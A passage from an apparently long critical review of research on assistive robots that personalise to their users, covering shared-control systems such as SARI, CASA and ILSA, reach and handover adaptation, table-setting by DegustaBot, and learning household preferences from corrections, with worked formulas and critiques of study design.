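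Newman also did not build a personalised model and show that it worked better. The pooled test comes closest, because the network had probably trained on data from the same people. If so, having some of a person's own data improved the result by about ten points. However, the training and test sequences may have come from the same attempt, seconds apart, with the same marshmallow and eye-tracker calibration. A fairer test would train on a person's first few attempts and test on later ones, preferably from another day.

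Each HARMONIC participant came only once, for about an hour and a half, so the data cannot show whether a model fitted to someone that day would still suit them a month later. The result could justify a calibration session when the robot arrives, but it provides no evidence that the robot should keep learning after that.

In discussing the results, Newman says only that people differ and that researchers should study how to build models that account for this. Newman makes the stronger claim, that general representations of behaviour are unlikely to provide value-aligned assistance, only in the chapter's conclusion. The results better support a narrower lesson, that designers who train a model of steering behaviour on a handful of people should expect it to do worse on the next user, perhaps much worse. The score for the least predictable of the eight people was 0.46, compared with 0.70 in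 the pooled test. This person's eye-movement score was an ordinary 0.71, so poor eye tracking is probably not the reason. How such errors would affect a user is unknown, because Newman did not connect the network to a robot.

### Differences in what people can reach

The evidence is clearer that a robot should adapt what it does to people's physical abilities. For example, a robot that helps someone dress must hold the sleeve close enough for them to get their arm in, but if it always brings the sleeve right up to their hand, they never use the movement they still have.

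In *GRACE*, Liu, Ju and colleagues (2025) predict which arm positions a person can reach from the scores that occupational therapists give in standard tests, such as picking up blocks or touching the top of the head. A neural network condenses the scores into four numbers. A second network predicts from these numbers whether a given combination of shoulder and elbow angles is within the person's reach. The training data came from 11 people aged 20 to 30, who took the tests in four setups, one without restraint and three with resistance bands that imitated the effects of stroke and other conditions. Liu and colleagues counted each person in each setup as a separate user, which gave them 43 users after they discarded one recording.

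The network predicted the reach of new users significantly better than one that ignored the scores (p < 0.001), even when training excluded all recordings of a participant or of a whole condition. But when Liu and colleagues trained and tested the network on people with the same condition, the scores did not significantly improve its predictions (p = 0.36). These results support adapting to the type and degree of impairment. They give no evidence that the method can distinguish between two people with the same condition, although with only 11 people the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

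Five of the participants put the bands back on and took a TV remote, a pill bottle and a water bottle from a real robot. They grasped the objects significantly more often when the robot used the predictions than when it assumed that everyone could reach 30 centimetres from their resting position. Their sense of using their own abilities was significantly weaker when it assumed a reach of only 10 centimetres. All five ranked the predictions as the most personalised option.

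Lagomarsino and Tassi (2025), in *Towards Online Robot Interaction Adaptation to Human Upper-limb Mobility Impairments*, adjust handovers joint by joint. Each joint has a severity score w, from 0 for full function to 1 for complete impairment. At the start of a handover, the furthest a joint may bend is

healthy limit − w × (healthy limit − starting angle − 10°)

For example, if a healthy elbow bends to 150° and the person starts at 20°, a severity of 0.5 lowers the limit to 90°, and a severity of 1 lowers it to 30°. The robot then looks for a position and orientation for the object that keep every joint within its limit and rely mostly on the healthier ones. In a simulation of two people, one with a worse elbow and the other with a worse shoulder, the robot's paths differed by an average of 16 centimetres in position and 77° in orientation, so one standard handover would have been far from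 right for at least one of them.

Ten healthy people took objects from a real robot, either standing with a locked elbow or sitting with a blocked wrist. When the robot adapted the handover to the locked elbow, they twisted and leaned significantly less than when it offered the object at a point comfortable for an unimpaired person. When it adapted to the blocked wrist, their other arm joints compensated less than when it chose the point nearest the hand. They also reported less physical demand and more confidence. But someone who has lived with a stiff elbow for years will have found their own ways around it, and may not want the handover that suits a student whose elbow has been locked for an hour.

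Both systems use personal information as an input to a general method. A therapist or researcher can supply it once, and the robot does not have to keep learning while the person's condition is stable. Liu and colleagues recommend frequent reassessment for people whose abilities are changing. A robot could do some of this itself by measuring how far its user reaches each day, but it would have to distinguish someone who can no longer reach the top shelf from someone who still can but lets the robot do it.

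## Learning a user's tasks from repeated joystick control

A therapist can measure how far someone reaches, but only daily use will show which doors, drawers and cups they want help with. Three systems learn such tasks from how people steer a robot arm. SARI copies how the user did a task before. ILSA adjusts a pretrained policy after each attempt. A system from September 2026 keeps a library of short programs and rewrites them when the user corrects the arm. All three improved with repetition and demonstrably learned tasks and rooms, but it is much less clear that they learned anything particular to the person.

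### Copying earlier sessions

SARI, short for Shared Autonomy across Repeated Interaction, does not need a list of goals. Jonnavittula and Losey built it from three neural networks. An encoder condenses the arm's positions and the user's joystick commands so far into a few numbers, z, that represent the task. A decoder produces the robot's motion from z and the arm's current position. A discriminator estimates how familiar the user's behaviour is, and this estimate sets the blending weight b.

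The encoder and decoder train together on recordings of past sessions. Training takes the first part of a recording and has the two networks predict the user's next command. It then adjusts them to reduce the loss

L = average of ‖a_human − a_robot‖²

where a_human is the command the user actually gave and a_robot is the decoder's prediction. Suppose that at one moment in opening the fridge the user steered 8 centimetres a second ahead and 6 to the left, while the decoder predicted 10 straight ahead. That moment contributes (8 − 10)² + (6 − 0)² = 40 to the average. As the loss falls, the decoder comes to move the arm the way this user moved it, detours included. Nobody labels the recordings as "fridge" or "cup". The encoder has to separate them because the same arm position calls for different commands in each.

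The encoder receives the user's commands but not the robot's own. If it received both, the arm could drift towards the fridge by itself, and the encoder could then treat the drift as evidence that the user wanted the fridge. In a test with a simulated user who steered for only half a second, SARI finished the reach closer to the right object than a network with no encoder did.

To train the discriminator, the software makes distorted copies of the recordings by bending the paths at random, and the network learns to tell the real ones from the copies. During use it looks at the latest position and command and gives one score, u, for "familiar" and another, v, for "unfamiliar". The confidence rule turns these into the robot's share of the motion:

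b = e^u / (e^u + e^v)

The value of b is 0.88 if the familiar score is two points higher and 0.12 if it is two points lower. Between sessions the robot adds the new recording to its collection and retrains all three networks.

Ten people, aged 22 on average, tested SARI in 2021. Their first targets were a notepad and a tape measure, which the researchers had already steered the robot to. The share of time people spent steering did not differ significantly between SARI and a standard method that was given both positions in advance, and both needed less steering than an arm with no assistance. Ten people are too few to prove the two methods equal, but SARI evidently didn't need much more steering despite starting without a list of targets.

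The participants then did two new tasks, reaching for a cup and opening the drawer that deadlocks the standard method, nine times each. The researchers retrained the robot after every three attempts. At first people had to steer the whole way. After six repetitions the robot did much of the drawer task itself, and people steered for significantly less of the time. One participant said that "by the end I didn't provide any assistance".

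That remark points to a problem with the loss. When someone lets go of the joystick because the robot is doing well, the recorded command is zero. Suppose the user steered at 10 centimetres a second in six runs and let go in another six. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, 5 centimetres a second. Unless the encoder learns to tell the two kinds of run apart, retraining would slow the robot down, even though the user let go because it was doing well. In the journal version of the paper, Jonnavittula and colleagues suggest storing only sessions in which the user corrects the robot, but they did not build this into the system.

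### Returning control when a task is unfamiliar

A robot that imitates past interactions also has to detect when the user is doing something else. One option is to run the decoder several times with small random changes and use disagreement among its outputs as a measure of uncertainty. Jonnavittula and colleagues tried this with a simulated user lifting a glass, a task the robot had seen five times. Small departures from the earlier runs made the robot withdraw its help, while the confidence score from SARI's separate discriminator stayed high throughout.

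CASA, the method by Zurek and colleagues that scores each known goal separately, bases the score on suboptimality, the extra cost of the user's path over the best path to that goal:

confidence = n / (2 × (λ + suboptimality))

where n is the number of time steps multiplied by the number of quantities the robot controls at each step, and λ is a constant. The user's share of the motion is 1 divided by the confidence, up to a maximum of 1. With n = 60, if λ and the suboptimality add up to 6, the confidence is 5 and the user keeps 20% of the control. If they add up to 60, the confidence is 0.5 and the user has all of it.

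In Zurek and colleagues' study, 11 people steered a simulated arm from a keyboard. On tasks the robot did not know, CASA gave back so much control that people did about as well as with no assistance, and significantly better than with ordinary blending. After they demonstrated each new task five times, the robot's help reduced the number of keys they had to press.

The journal version of SARI reports a second study, in which CASA did much worse. Ten new participants, aged 27 on average, used a real arm to drop a lemon into a pan, pour soup and stir. The robot had been trained on only the lemon task when they first poured, and on only the lemon and soup tasks when they first stirred. The researchers capped b at 0.6 so that people could always override the arm. During the unfamiliar tasks, CASA stayed close to this cap, apparently misidentifying the new task as an old one, and people took significantly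 longer. SARI's confidence was significantly lower. On familiar tasks, SARI also pulled against the user less often than CASA, and nine of the ten participants preferred it to both CASA and unassisted control.

It is hard to know how much of this is due to CASA's method. Jonnavittula and colleagues had to build their own version, which took over 8 hours to train each model, compared with under 10 minutes for SARI. CASA depends on a learned cost function, and if that function barely distinguishes good paths from bad ones, every path will have a low suboptimality and the confidence will be high. Pouring and stirring may have been too hard for it to learn well.

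SARI has its own weak spot, which is a new goal close to an old one. Besides the error limit for a robot fully convinced of the wrong goal, Jonnavittula and colleagues proved one for a robot that is only partly convinced. Let d be the distance between the two goals, and let σ_old and σ_new be the amount of random variation in the user's commands in past sessions and now. For an idealised robot that has learned the past sessions perfectly,

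expected b = exp(−d² / 2S) / √(2πS), with S = σ_old² + σ_new²

error limit = expected b × (σ_old² / S) × d

In the proof, each command equals the distance left to the goal, so everything is in metres. If both σ are 0.1, the error limit is about a millimetre for a new goal 50 centimetres from the old one, and 4.5 centimetres for one 30 centimetres away. At 15 centimetres the formula for b exceeds 1, so the other limit applies. Without a cap on b, that limit is the full 15 centimetres, which means the arm might never leave the old goal. Errors in simulation were smaller, but the pattern is awkward for a kitchen, where people keep similar things side by side.

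The formula also works less well for people with unsteady hands, because their scattered past commands make more of the new ones look familiar. If both σ are 0.2 instead of 0.1, the limit at 30 centimetres rises from 4.5 to 12 centimetres. Zurek and colleagues warn of the opposite problem with CASA, where a very unsteady user doing a known task may appear to be doing a new one and so lose the robot's help.

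### Adjusting a policy after every attempt

SARI's users had to repeat a task three times before the robot's first update. In *Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy*, Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2024) describe ILSA, a system that updates after every attempt. They argue that SARI and CASA add new tasks to what a robot can do, but that a robot also needs to adapt within a task it already knows, for instance when the cereal is under a shelf.

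ILSA starts with a policy trained on a rough outline of the task. For each task, a program generates 50 simulated trajectories made of straight lines between the main steps, such as grasping a container of cereal, moving it next to the bowl and pouring. The program also generates plausible joystick commands to go with them. The simulation has no shelves or other obstacles.

During use, the policy computes a motion from the scene and the user's command. If this motion is within 60 degrees of the command, the arm carries it out. Otherwise the arm pauses briefly as a warning, and if the user keeps pushing the same way, it follows the command. This returns control to the user without the system having to determine whether the task is familiar.

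After each attempt, the software fine-tunes the policy in a way meant to get a lot out of a single run:

1. It tidies the recording. Suppose the policy lifts the arm into the shelf and the user pulls it back down. Training on the raw recording would teach the robot to go up and then down. The software therefore replaces the whole stretch, from where the policy's own movement began to where the user's override ended, with a straight line.
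2. It trains two outputs on different data. The network first produces a motion from the scene alone, then a final one that also takes account of the joystick. The new runs train both outputs, but the simulated trajectories train only the first. If the software just mixed one new run with 50 simulated ones, the new run would make up only 2% of the examples.
3. It updates only the part of the network that interprets the scene and leaves the rest as it was.

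The straight-line rule works for mistakes like the one with the shelf, but it can erase a user's preference. Suppose the policy carries a mug towards a laptop, and the user takes over, steers around the laptop and lets the policy resume on the far side. A straight line from where the user took over to where the policy resumed passes over the laptop, so the robot would train on the path the user had avoided.

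Twenty people with no experience of steering robots took part in the main study. Ten used ILSA and direct teleoperation, and the other ten used teleoperation and a static version of the same pretrained policy. Each did two tasks four times, with the objects in different places. One was to fetch cereal from under a shelf and pour it into a bowl on top. The other was to open a drawer, pick up a pill bottle from behind it and put the bottle inside. The average times with ILSA were:

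| Task | First trial | After three trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cereal | 92.1 s | 47.9 s |
| Pill bottle | 82.0 s | 52.7 s |

By the fourth trial, people were significantly faster with ILSA than with the static policy on both tasks (p < 0.01 for the cereal and p < 0.001 for the pill bottle). The two groups did not differ significantly when they steered without help, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the gap. Over all four trials, ILSA was also faster than teleoperation, by 13% on the cereal task and 51% on the pill bottle.

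### Rewriting skills from corrections

Fu and colleagues store what the robot has learned in a library of short programs, outside the neural network. The language model that proposes goals also writes a program for each, such as "open the oven". Fu and colleagues describe the method as a particle filter, a standard way of tracking something hidden, in this case the user's goal, by keeping a set of guesses and reweighting them as evidence arrives.

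The software asks the language model for goals many times over and groups the answers that mean the same thing. It stops when

1 − (goals proposed only once / all proposals) ≥ 0.95

and drops the goals that came up only once. Suppose that 20 proposals include 12 for opening the oven, 7 for picking up a sponge and 1 for something else. The oven starts with a weight of 12/19, or 0.63, and the sponge with 0.37.

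Each joystick command then multiplies a goal's weight by a factor proportional to e^(β × cos A), where A is the angle between the command and the motion that would serve the goal. If β = 2 and the user pushes almost straight towards the sponge (cos A = 0.9) and well to one side of the oven (cos A = 0.3), the ratio of the sponge's weight to the oven's grows by a factor of 3.3. The sponge's weight rises to 0.66 after one push and to 0.87 after the second. Once a goal's weight passes 0.8, the robot begins to help, but with a b of only 0.1. No weight can exceed 0.95, which makes it easier for the user to change their mind.

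If the user pushes more than 90 degrees away from the motion for every proposed goal, the robot stops helping, and the language model takes this into account in its next proposals. That rule would often miss the mistake in the drawer example, because the drawer and the notepad lie in much the same direction. With the low b, however, the arm in that example would stop only 3 centimetres short of the handle, compared with 18 at a b of 0.6.

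The robot learns after a task is over. The software reduces the user's joystick path to a few points and gives these to the language model as an example. If the library has no program for the task, the model writes one. If the library already has one, the model revises it in light of the correction. The next time the user starts the task, the robot fetches the program and runs it.

Twelve people from a university campus, aged 22 on average, compared this system with teleoperation, SAPS and Casper. In two scenes the robot had been prepared for the tasks, with ten extra demonstrations of each task for SAPS and a ready-made library for the new system and Casper. The new system succeeded more often than SAPS and Casper and took less time. Casper often inferred the wrong task, and people had to keep overriding it until it found the right one.

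A third scene was unfamiliar to every system. The new system's library started empty, so participants had to steer through the whole task on the first attempt. The robot had programs it could use to help on the next two attempts, and by the third everyone succeeded within the 90-second limit. SAPS succeeded about 67% of the time, even though its users told it their goal aloud. Eleven of the twelve participants liked the new system best, and one preferred teleoperation.

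However, direct teleoperation had similar success rates and completion times to the new system. Learning reduced how much people had to steer, but the 100% success rate does not mean that it let them do something they could not do alone. Less steering may matter more to someone whose hand tires after ten minutes than to a student, but the study did not include such users.

### Keeping old tasks while learning new ones

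A neural network stores everything it learns in the same parameters, so training on a new task can overwrite what it learned about an old one. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, is a particular danger for a robot that updates often from little data.

SARI avoids forgetting earlier tasks by keeping every recording and retraining on all of them. Each recording takes up 72 kilobytes, so a user who did 20 tasks a day would fill only about half a gigabyte a year. In the last part of the 2021 study, participants returned to their earlier tasks. The amount of steering needed did not differ significantly between a model trained on all the tasks and one trained only on the current one, whether the target was the cup, the notepad or the tape measure.

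All three of those tasks are reaches to a fixed point, which is the easy case. With simulated users, SARI's accuracy stayed about the same as the number of goals grew to 20, but its performance got worse as it learned up to eight kitchen skills, which is not many for a kitchen, let alone a home. Jonnavittula and colleagues attribute this to different skills passing through similar positions. When the arm hovers over the table, the user may be about to push a bowl or stab a piece of fruit. The recordings of both skills are still in the collection, so the problem is more confusion than forgetting, and storing more recordings will not necessarily fix it. The researchers suggest using separate models for different settings, such as cooking and eating.

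ILSA protects its general knowledge of the task by keeping the simulated trajectories in its training data and leaving most of the network unchanged. One researcher tested this by doing the cereal task with several versions of the system, in five rounds of four trials each. With the full version, the task took 55.2 seconds on the first trial and 35.6 on the fourth. Versions that trained only on new data, or updated the whole network, improved less and did badly when the objects were in very different places from before. This is useful evidence that the full version's updates did not ruin the policy's general knowledge. But Tao and colleagues do not report taking the shelf away again, or having the robot learn one task and then return to an earlier one.

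A library of programs has an advantage here, because rewriting "open the oven" does not change "clean the plate". Within a single skill, though, the language model works from the user's most recent correction. If that correction was accidental, it could make a good program worse, and Fu and colleagues' three attempts were too few to show how often this would happen.

### Separating the robot's learning from other changes

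Both the user and the robot can improve between a first attempt and a third. In *One Body, Two Minds*, people became 23% faster over three attempts with a robotic hand that was not learning from them. A similar gain from practice would account for a fair part of ILSA's 36% improvement on the pill bottle. The ILSA study also included a group whose policy stayed static. Those users started with the same policy and had as much practice as the others, but they ended up significantly slower. Of the studies of the three systems, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of updating the policy.

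Fu and colleagues' comparison with SAPS does not isolate the effect of memory. Participants repeated the unfamiliar scene only with the new system, so its 100% comes from a third attempt, while the 67% for SAPS comes from a single one. The systems also differ in almost everything else, including how they infer goals and how much control they take. Some participants complained that SAPS "often resisted their inputs", which has more to do with how it blends user and robot control than with memory. A fairer test would compare the new system with a copy whose library stayed empty, over the same three attempts.

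The results also depend a good deal on who runs the study. Zhou and colleagues, who developed SAPS, found that it clearly beat teleoperation on a real arm, but Fu and colleagues found teleoperation as good as their own system and better liked than SAPS. This may be because Zhou and colleagues' participants watched the arm through a webcam and had 50 seconds, while Fu and colleagues' sat beside the table and had 90. CASA's results changed just as much when another team tested it. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, reviewed 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found no common benchmark that would settle such disagreements. About a fifth of the papers had fewer than two participants, and the median among the rest was 10, so the studies discussed here are at least typical in size.

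The significance tests for SARI overstate its sample sizes by treating each person's three attempts as if they came from three different people. Their degrees of freedom correspond to 30 trials per method rather than 10 people. The large effects, such as the drop in steering on the drawer task, would probably still be significant in a stricter analysis.

None of the three teams tested whether the data had to come from the same user, which is the most important gap in the evidence for continual personalisation. Kaifosh and Reardon tested this for hand gestures by trying each person's model on everyone else. A similar test here would have one person teach the robot to open the drawer and a second person then take the joystick. If the robot helped the second person just as much, it would have learned about the drawer rather than about the first person.

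There is some reason to expect that result. In SARI's second study, the researchers saved time by training every model on an expert's demonstrations, and nine out of ten participants still preferred SARI. ILSA's users all had to avoid the same shelf, so one person's experience of it could presumably have helped the next. This evidence still counts against a policy fixed at the factory, since no manufacturer can know where a customer's shelves are. It supports a robot that keeps learning its surroundings, and such a robot could share what it learned across the household.

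The studies were also very short for systems meant to learn over months. Participants repeated each new task nine times with SARI, four times with ILSA and three times in Fu and colleagues' study. None of the papers mentions a second visit, so they leave untested whether the help would still suit the user even a day later. The only participant identified as disabled in any of the papers was a regular user of robot arms who tried SARI by video link for an hour. This person completed six runs across three methods and spent a smaller share of the time steering with SARI than without help. But the robot had already learned both tasks from an expert, so the session did not test how well a disabled user can teach it.

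## Learning household preferences from corrections, including when they change

A robot can get food to someone's mouth and still feed them badly. Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*, capture this by giving their simulated users a reward with two parts:

user's reward = task reward + preference reward

The task reward depends on whether the food arrives. The preference reward penalises spills, accidental contact and too much force, and users weight these penalties differently. A robot given only the task reward isn't rewarded for being gentle. SARI, ILSA and the skill library mostly learned which task a user was doing and what stood in the way. Learning how someone wants a task done needs different evidence, and jobs such as setting a table are a good source because the finished table shows what the person wanted.

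### Setting a table from past examples

*DegustaBot* (Newman, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) uses a pretrained vision-language model, without updating its parameters, to set a table the way a particular person would. The model receives pictures of tables the person set earlier and the order in which they placed the items. It then chooses plates, cups and cutlery for a new table and gives each a position and an angle.

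To collect data on real preferences, the researchers asked 199 people online to set five virtual tables each, which produced 995 arrangements. People could choose from 25 each of plates, cups, forks, knives and spoons, and drag them anywhere. The model had to predict one of a person's tables from up to four others.

The main measure of success was the root mean squared deviation (RMSD):

RMSD = √(average squared distance between each item's predicted and actual position)

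The software first slides and turns the whole predicted arrangement to fit the real one as closely as possible. Distances are fractions of the picture's size. If the plate and cup are right but the fork is off by a tenth of the picture's width, the RMSD is at most 0.047. Because of the sliding, a perfect place setting at the wrong end of the table scores zero error, even if the person's wheelchair fits only at the other end.

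Participants also rated their own tables before and after the software disturbed them. In the fuller results in Newman's thesis, only 30% of people still found their table acceptable after random disturbances with an RMSD below 0.05, compared with 97% after what Newman calls structured noise. Nearly everyone may therefore accept one table while most people reject another with the same RMSD, so RMSD is a rough guide to whether a user would be satisfied.

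The thesis compares the best version of DegustaBot with several other ways of predicting the hidden table:

| Source of the prediction | RMSD within 0.05 | RMSD within 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, repairing their disturbed table | 78.7% | 92.0% |
| A copy of one of the person's earlier tables | 58.6% | 74.5% |
| DegustaBot, best version | 48.3% | 66.6% |
| Other people, shown four earlier tables | 43.2% | 66.9% |
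| A table from the most similar set in the rest of the data | 5.2% | 18.2% |

The gap between the second row and the last is the best evidence so far that people differ in their preferences, as distinct from their steering or reach. Copying a person's own earlier table came close more than ten times as often as borrowing from a similar set. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, though, because the software measured similarity from general image features, which may reflect the colour of the plates more than their layout. A better way of finding like-minded people might narrow the gap.

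Plain copying beat DegustaBot, but it had an unfair advantage because it was given the exact position of every item, while DegustaBot had to work from pictures. The models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. Still, repeating the previous arrangement is a strong alternative, at least for a table where the person wants much the same thing every day.

Choosing the right items was much harder. With no examples, one version of DegustaBot picked exactly the right item 3.7% of the time, about as often as choosing at random from 25 forks or 25 plates would. Accuracy rose to 9.0% with two examples and was 8.9% with four. The average RMSD fell from 0.173 with no examples to 0.109 with two and 0.100 with four. Most of the improvement therefore came from the first two examples.

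### A frozen model with a personal memory

DegustaBot has the same parameters for everyone, but its output depends on pictures from the user's own history. Whether it counts as a fixed policy therefore depends on whether those pictures are updated. If a technician takes four photographs on the first day and the robot uses them for years, the robot is personalised once and then fixed. If it photographs the table after every dinner and replaces the oldest picture, it continually personalises itself without any training.

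The second arrangement also handles change rather well. When someone switches to a new layout, all the old examples are replaced after four dinners. Since four examples were only slightly better than two, the robot could keep a shorter history and drop the old layout sooner. However, with so few examples, one unusual dinner, such as a birthday party, makes up a quarter or half of the robot's evidence.

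This weakens the case against large pretrained models more than it weakens the case for continual personalisation. A frozen model can treat people differently if it is given each person's recent history, so Newman's objection that population-level models treat everyone alike need not apply to it. Newman still concludes that examples in a prompt were not enough by themselves, and proposes using corrections to refine the model's picture of the user.

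### Updating scores after each correction

Bootstrapped logistic regression for human-agent collaboration (BLR-HAC) is a method for learning preferences from corrections, including when those preferences change. Newman, Paxton and colleagues (2024) tested it on a simulated cupboard-filling task in *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration*. The person picks an object, the robot puts it somewhere, and the person moves it if the robot was wrong.

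BLR-HAC combines two models. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, trains in advance on 1,000 simulated users. From a user's behaviour it produces a grid of scores with one row for each object and one column for each location. This grid is a small linear model of what the user wants, and the robot puts each object in the free location with the highest score. From then on, only the grid changes:

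new scores = old scores − α × (R − C)

R is a grid with a 1 where the robot put the object and 0s everywhere else. C is the same kind of grid, with the 1 where the person moved the object. The learning rate α sets how much one correction counts.

Suppose the scores for a blue bowl are 0.6 for the top shelf and 0.2 for the bottom shelf. The robot puts the bowl on top and the person moves it down. With α = 0.3, the rule gives

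top shelf: 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3

bottom shelf: 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5

The robot will put the bowl on the bottom shelf next time. If the person leaves an object where it is, R and C are the same and nothing changes. This treats silence sensibly, because the robot does not take it as approval.

The learning rate strongly affects how many corrections the robot needs. At α = 0.05, the same bowl would need five corrections before the robot switched shelves. Newman and colleagues used α = 10, the highest value they tried for the linear models. If the starting scores were as small as those in the example, the robot would switch after a single correction. This would work well if users never made mistakes, but a real user could change the robot's behaviour by putting one bowl on the wrong shelf in a hurry.

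The rule as tested cannot learn that all blue objects go on the bottom shelf, as the robot in Newman's example does. Each object has its own row, so moving the blue bowl changes nothing for a blue mug. Newman's thesis describes a related experiment that addresses this by scoring properties such as material and shape instead of individual objects. Correcting where a glass bowl goes then also affects where a glass cup goes. In simulation, this version learned slightly faster and could place objects it had never encountered, if the user treated similar objects alike. When the user did not, separate rows worked better. Real kitchens probably involve both kinds of preference, such as a rule for most of the glasses and a special place for one mug.

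### How well it did, and what an update costs

Newman and colleagues used three sizes of cupboard, with 5, 10 and 25 objects and as many locations. Before the grid was updated, when the robot relied only on its training, the transformer's scores gave the right placement 77.1% of the time in the smallest cupboard, 67.3% in the middle one and 41.2% in the largest. A linear model with the same kind of grid, trained on the same simulated users, was right 66.5%, 51.8% and 28.9% of the time.

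Newman and colleagues call these figures zero-shot accuracy, which usually means performance without any examples. But the transformer's input can contain up to 50 entries from the same user's recent behaviour, including corrections. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from earlier data about the user, much as with DegustaBot's pictures.

When the preference was stable, BLR-HAC did about as well over 20 rounds as a version that fine-tuned the whole transformer between rounds. Its updates take only 2 × objects × locations arithmetic operations, or 1,250 in the largest cupboard, compared with about 400 million for the transformer. Newman and colleagues argue that the difference matters because people dislike waiting for an idle robot. The argument is weak for a model this small, since an ordinary laptop does billions of operations a second. It would be stronger for a household robot running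 a model with billions of parameters, which would be impractical to retrain after every correction.

The test most relevant to continual personalisation came after round 10, when the simulated user switched to a different, randomly chosen preference without telling the robot. Every method got worse, but BLR-HAC's accuracy dropped least in all three cupboards. However, the fine-tuned transformer recovered faster in the largest cupboard, and Newman and colleagues say they found mixed support for BLR-HAC's ability to recover.

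They suggest that the transformer made better use of the larger amount of data. The size of the grid probably matters too. Each location holds one object, so the robot needs to know a user's second and third choices as well as their favourite. A round of five corrections can change ten of the small cupboard's 25 scores, while a round of 25 corrections can change at most 50 of the large cupboard's 625. So a person who completely reorganises a large cupboard would have to correct the robot for a long time.

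Newman and colleagues did not include a comparison with a frozen transformer that takes the user's latest behaviour as input. Because the input would cover only recent behaviour, the old preference would soon drop out of it, and the transformer might recover without any updating. Without that comparison, the results show that a robot can follow a change in preference by updating its parameters, but not that it has to update them to do so.

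### Simulated corrections and real ones

BLR-HAC's users were all simulated, and they corrected every error immediately by moving the object to exactly the right place. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that such direct corrections made learning easier. The users' simulated preferences also clustered around four types in the training data, which gives a pretrained model a good chance of starting close to a user's preferences.

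DegustaBot did much worse on real people's tables than on simulated preferences such as "all red utensils". *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) argues that data generated from organising rules lacks the variety of real preferences, so its researchers instead collected 432 arrangements from real users across five organising tasks.

Real corrections are also imprecise. In the table-setting study, people set a table and then repaired it a moment later, after it had been disturbed. They came within an RMSD of 0.05 of their original arrangement only 79% of the time. A robot that treats a fork's final position as exact would learn some details that its owner never cared about. Imprecision matters less for shelves, because a bowl is usually on one shelf or the other.

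Some evidence suggests that robots can cope with imprecise feedback. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), 12 people corrected a robot arm's behaviour in a one-hour session, watching the arm in simulation for safety. The robot's learned reward function updated after each correction, so people saw the combined effect of their corrections so far. The researchers then combined these corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and the method had learned the user's reward by the end of the sequence. This is encouraging, but the study tested paid participants who gave an hour of attention, which is very different from occasional corrections at home over months.

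### Telling a change from an exception

In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) analysed what a robot needs if preferences change. Their assistant keeps a written memory for each user. It asks a question before acting if it has no relevant memory, and revises the memory if the user objects to the result.

Questions and objections provably solve different problems. Suppose a user's preference changes K times over T tasks, and the robot asks questions only when it is unsure. After a change, it is still confident in the old preference, so it doesn't ask. Without feedback on its actions, it can keep serving Coke to someone who now wants Sprite, and its errors grow in proportion to T. If it updates after the first objection to each change, it makes at most K errors. Questions help when the robot knows too little about what the user wants. If each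 question has m equally informative answers, k questions reduce the chance of an error to at most 1/mᵏ, so two questions with four answers each reduce it to at most 1 in 16.

The first result supports Newman's emphasis on corrections, but only for a robot that never checks whether a preference still holds. A robot that asked "Still Coke?" before every tenth drink would make at most nine errors after each change, even if the user never corrected it. This might suit a user who can answer a question but cannot easily take the wrong drink back to the kitchen.

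The proof also assumes that an objection reveals what the user now wants in general. In one of Liang and colleagues' own examples, Kate usually wants Coke but prefers tea when she is sleepy. A robot that replaced "Coke" with "tea" after her first objection would be wrong again once she was no longer sleepy. The robot needs to add a condition to its memory rather than overwrite it, because she has not changed her mind.

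Sometimes a correction is a temporary exception, with no condition that explains it. *AdaHome* (2026), which describes a smart-home assistant, includes a test for such deviations in which a user chooses A twice, then B once, then A again. A robot that always follows the latest choice makes two errors, one on the exception and one on the return to normal. The robot in the cup example that waits for two contrary responses makes only one, but it makes one more error than the first robot when a change is permanent. The best rule therefore depends on whether exceptions or lasting changes are more common, and a designer cannot work that out from the algorithm.

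The AdaHome test does not answer that question either, because it used a constructed set of commands. It does show that retaining a stable preference can be hard. A standard system that looked up similar past interactions got stable preferences right only 52.5% of the time.

### Following simulated people for days

BLR-HAC's users only put objects away, whereas *COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025) simulates whole days in a house. A language model plays a person with a job, habits and a personality. Every hour from 9 am to 9 pm, it decides what the person wants to do and divides this into tasks. A simulated robot watches the first task and tries to help with the rest. For instance, if the person starts their morning hygiene, the robot might offer a toothbrush. At the end of the day, the person tells the robot which help was useful and why.

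The robot that Ma and colleagues tested keeps a profile of the person's traits and habits. A vision-language model guesses what the person might be doing, and two classifiers, retrained each day, discard guesses that do not fit the profile, the time or what the person did earlier. They scored the robot from 0 to 1, with penalties for both unwanted help and missed opportunities to help. On the last day it averaged 0.505 with one person in one house and 0.465 with one person who moved to a new house each day. When it rotated among three people, it scored 0.439 in one house and 0.344 across three houses.

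Its performance improved over the days, while that of a robot that only had past events added to its prompt hardly improved. This tempers the optimistic reading of DegustaBot. A few pictures may be enough for a robot to learn how someone sets a table, but a list of past activities was not enough for the prompted robot to predict what the person would do next.

The most relevant result compares learning from the same person with learning from other people, which the studies of SARI, ILSA and the skill library did not do. After training with a person in four houses, the robot scored 0.465 with the same person in a fifth, compared with 0.269 for a robot without that training. After training with three people, it scored 0.343 with a fourth, compared with 0.258. Training with the same person therefore raised the score by more than twice as much, even though it took four days rather than nine.

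The simulation partly builds in this result, which supporters of personalisation would expect, because Ma and colleagues designed the simulated people to have distinct personalities. Their traits varied more than those of real people usually do, with an average standard deviation of 0.94 on a five-point scale, compared with a normal range of 0.7 to 0.9. Other people's data would presumably be more useful if the people were more similar.

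The profile of the person's traits also mattered mainly for telling people apart. Removing it lowered the robot's score only from 0.505 to 0.481 with a single person in one house, but from 0.439 to 0.239 with three people taking turns in that house. For someone who lives alone, a record of what they usually do at each time of day may be nearly as good as a profile of their traits.

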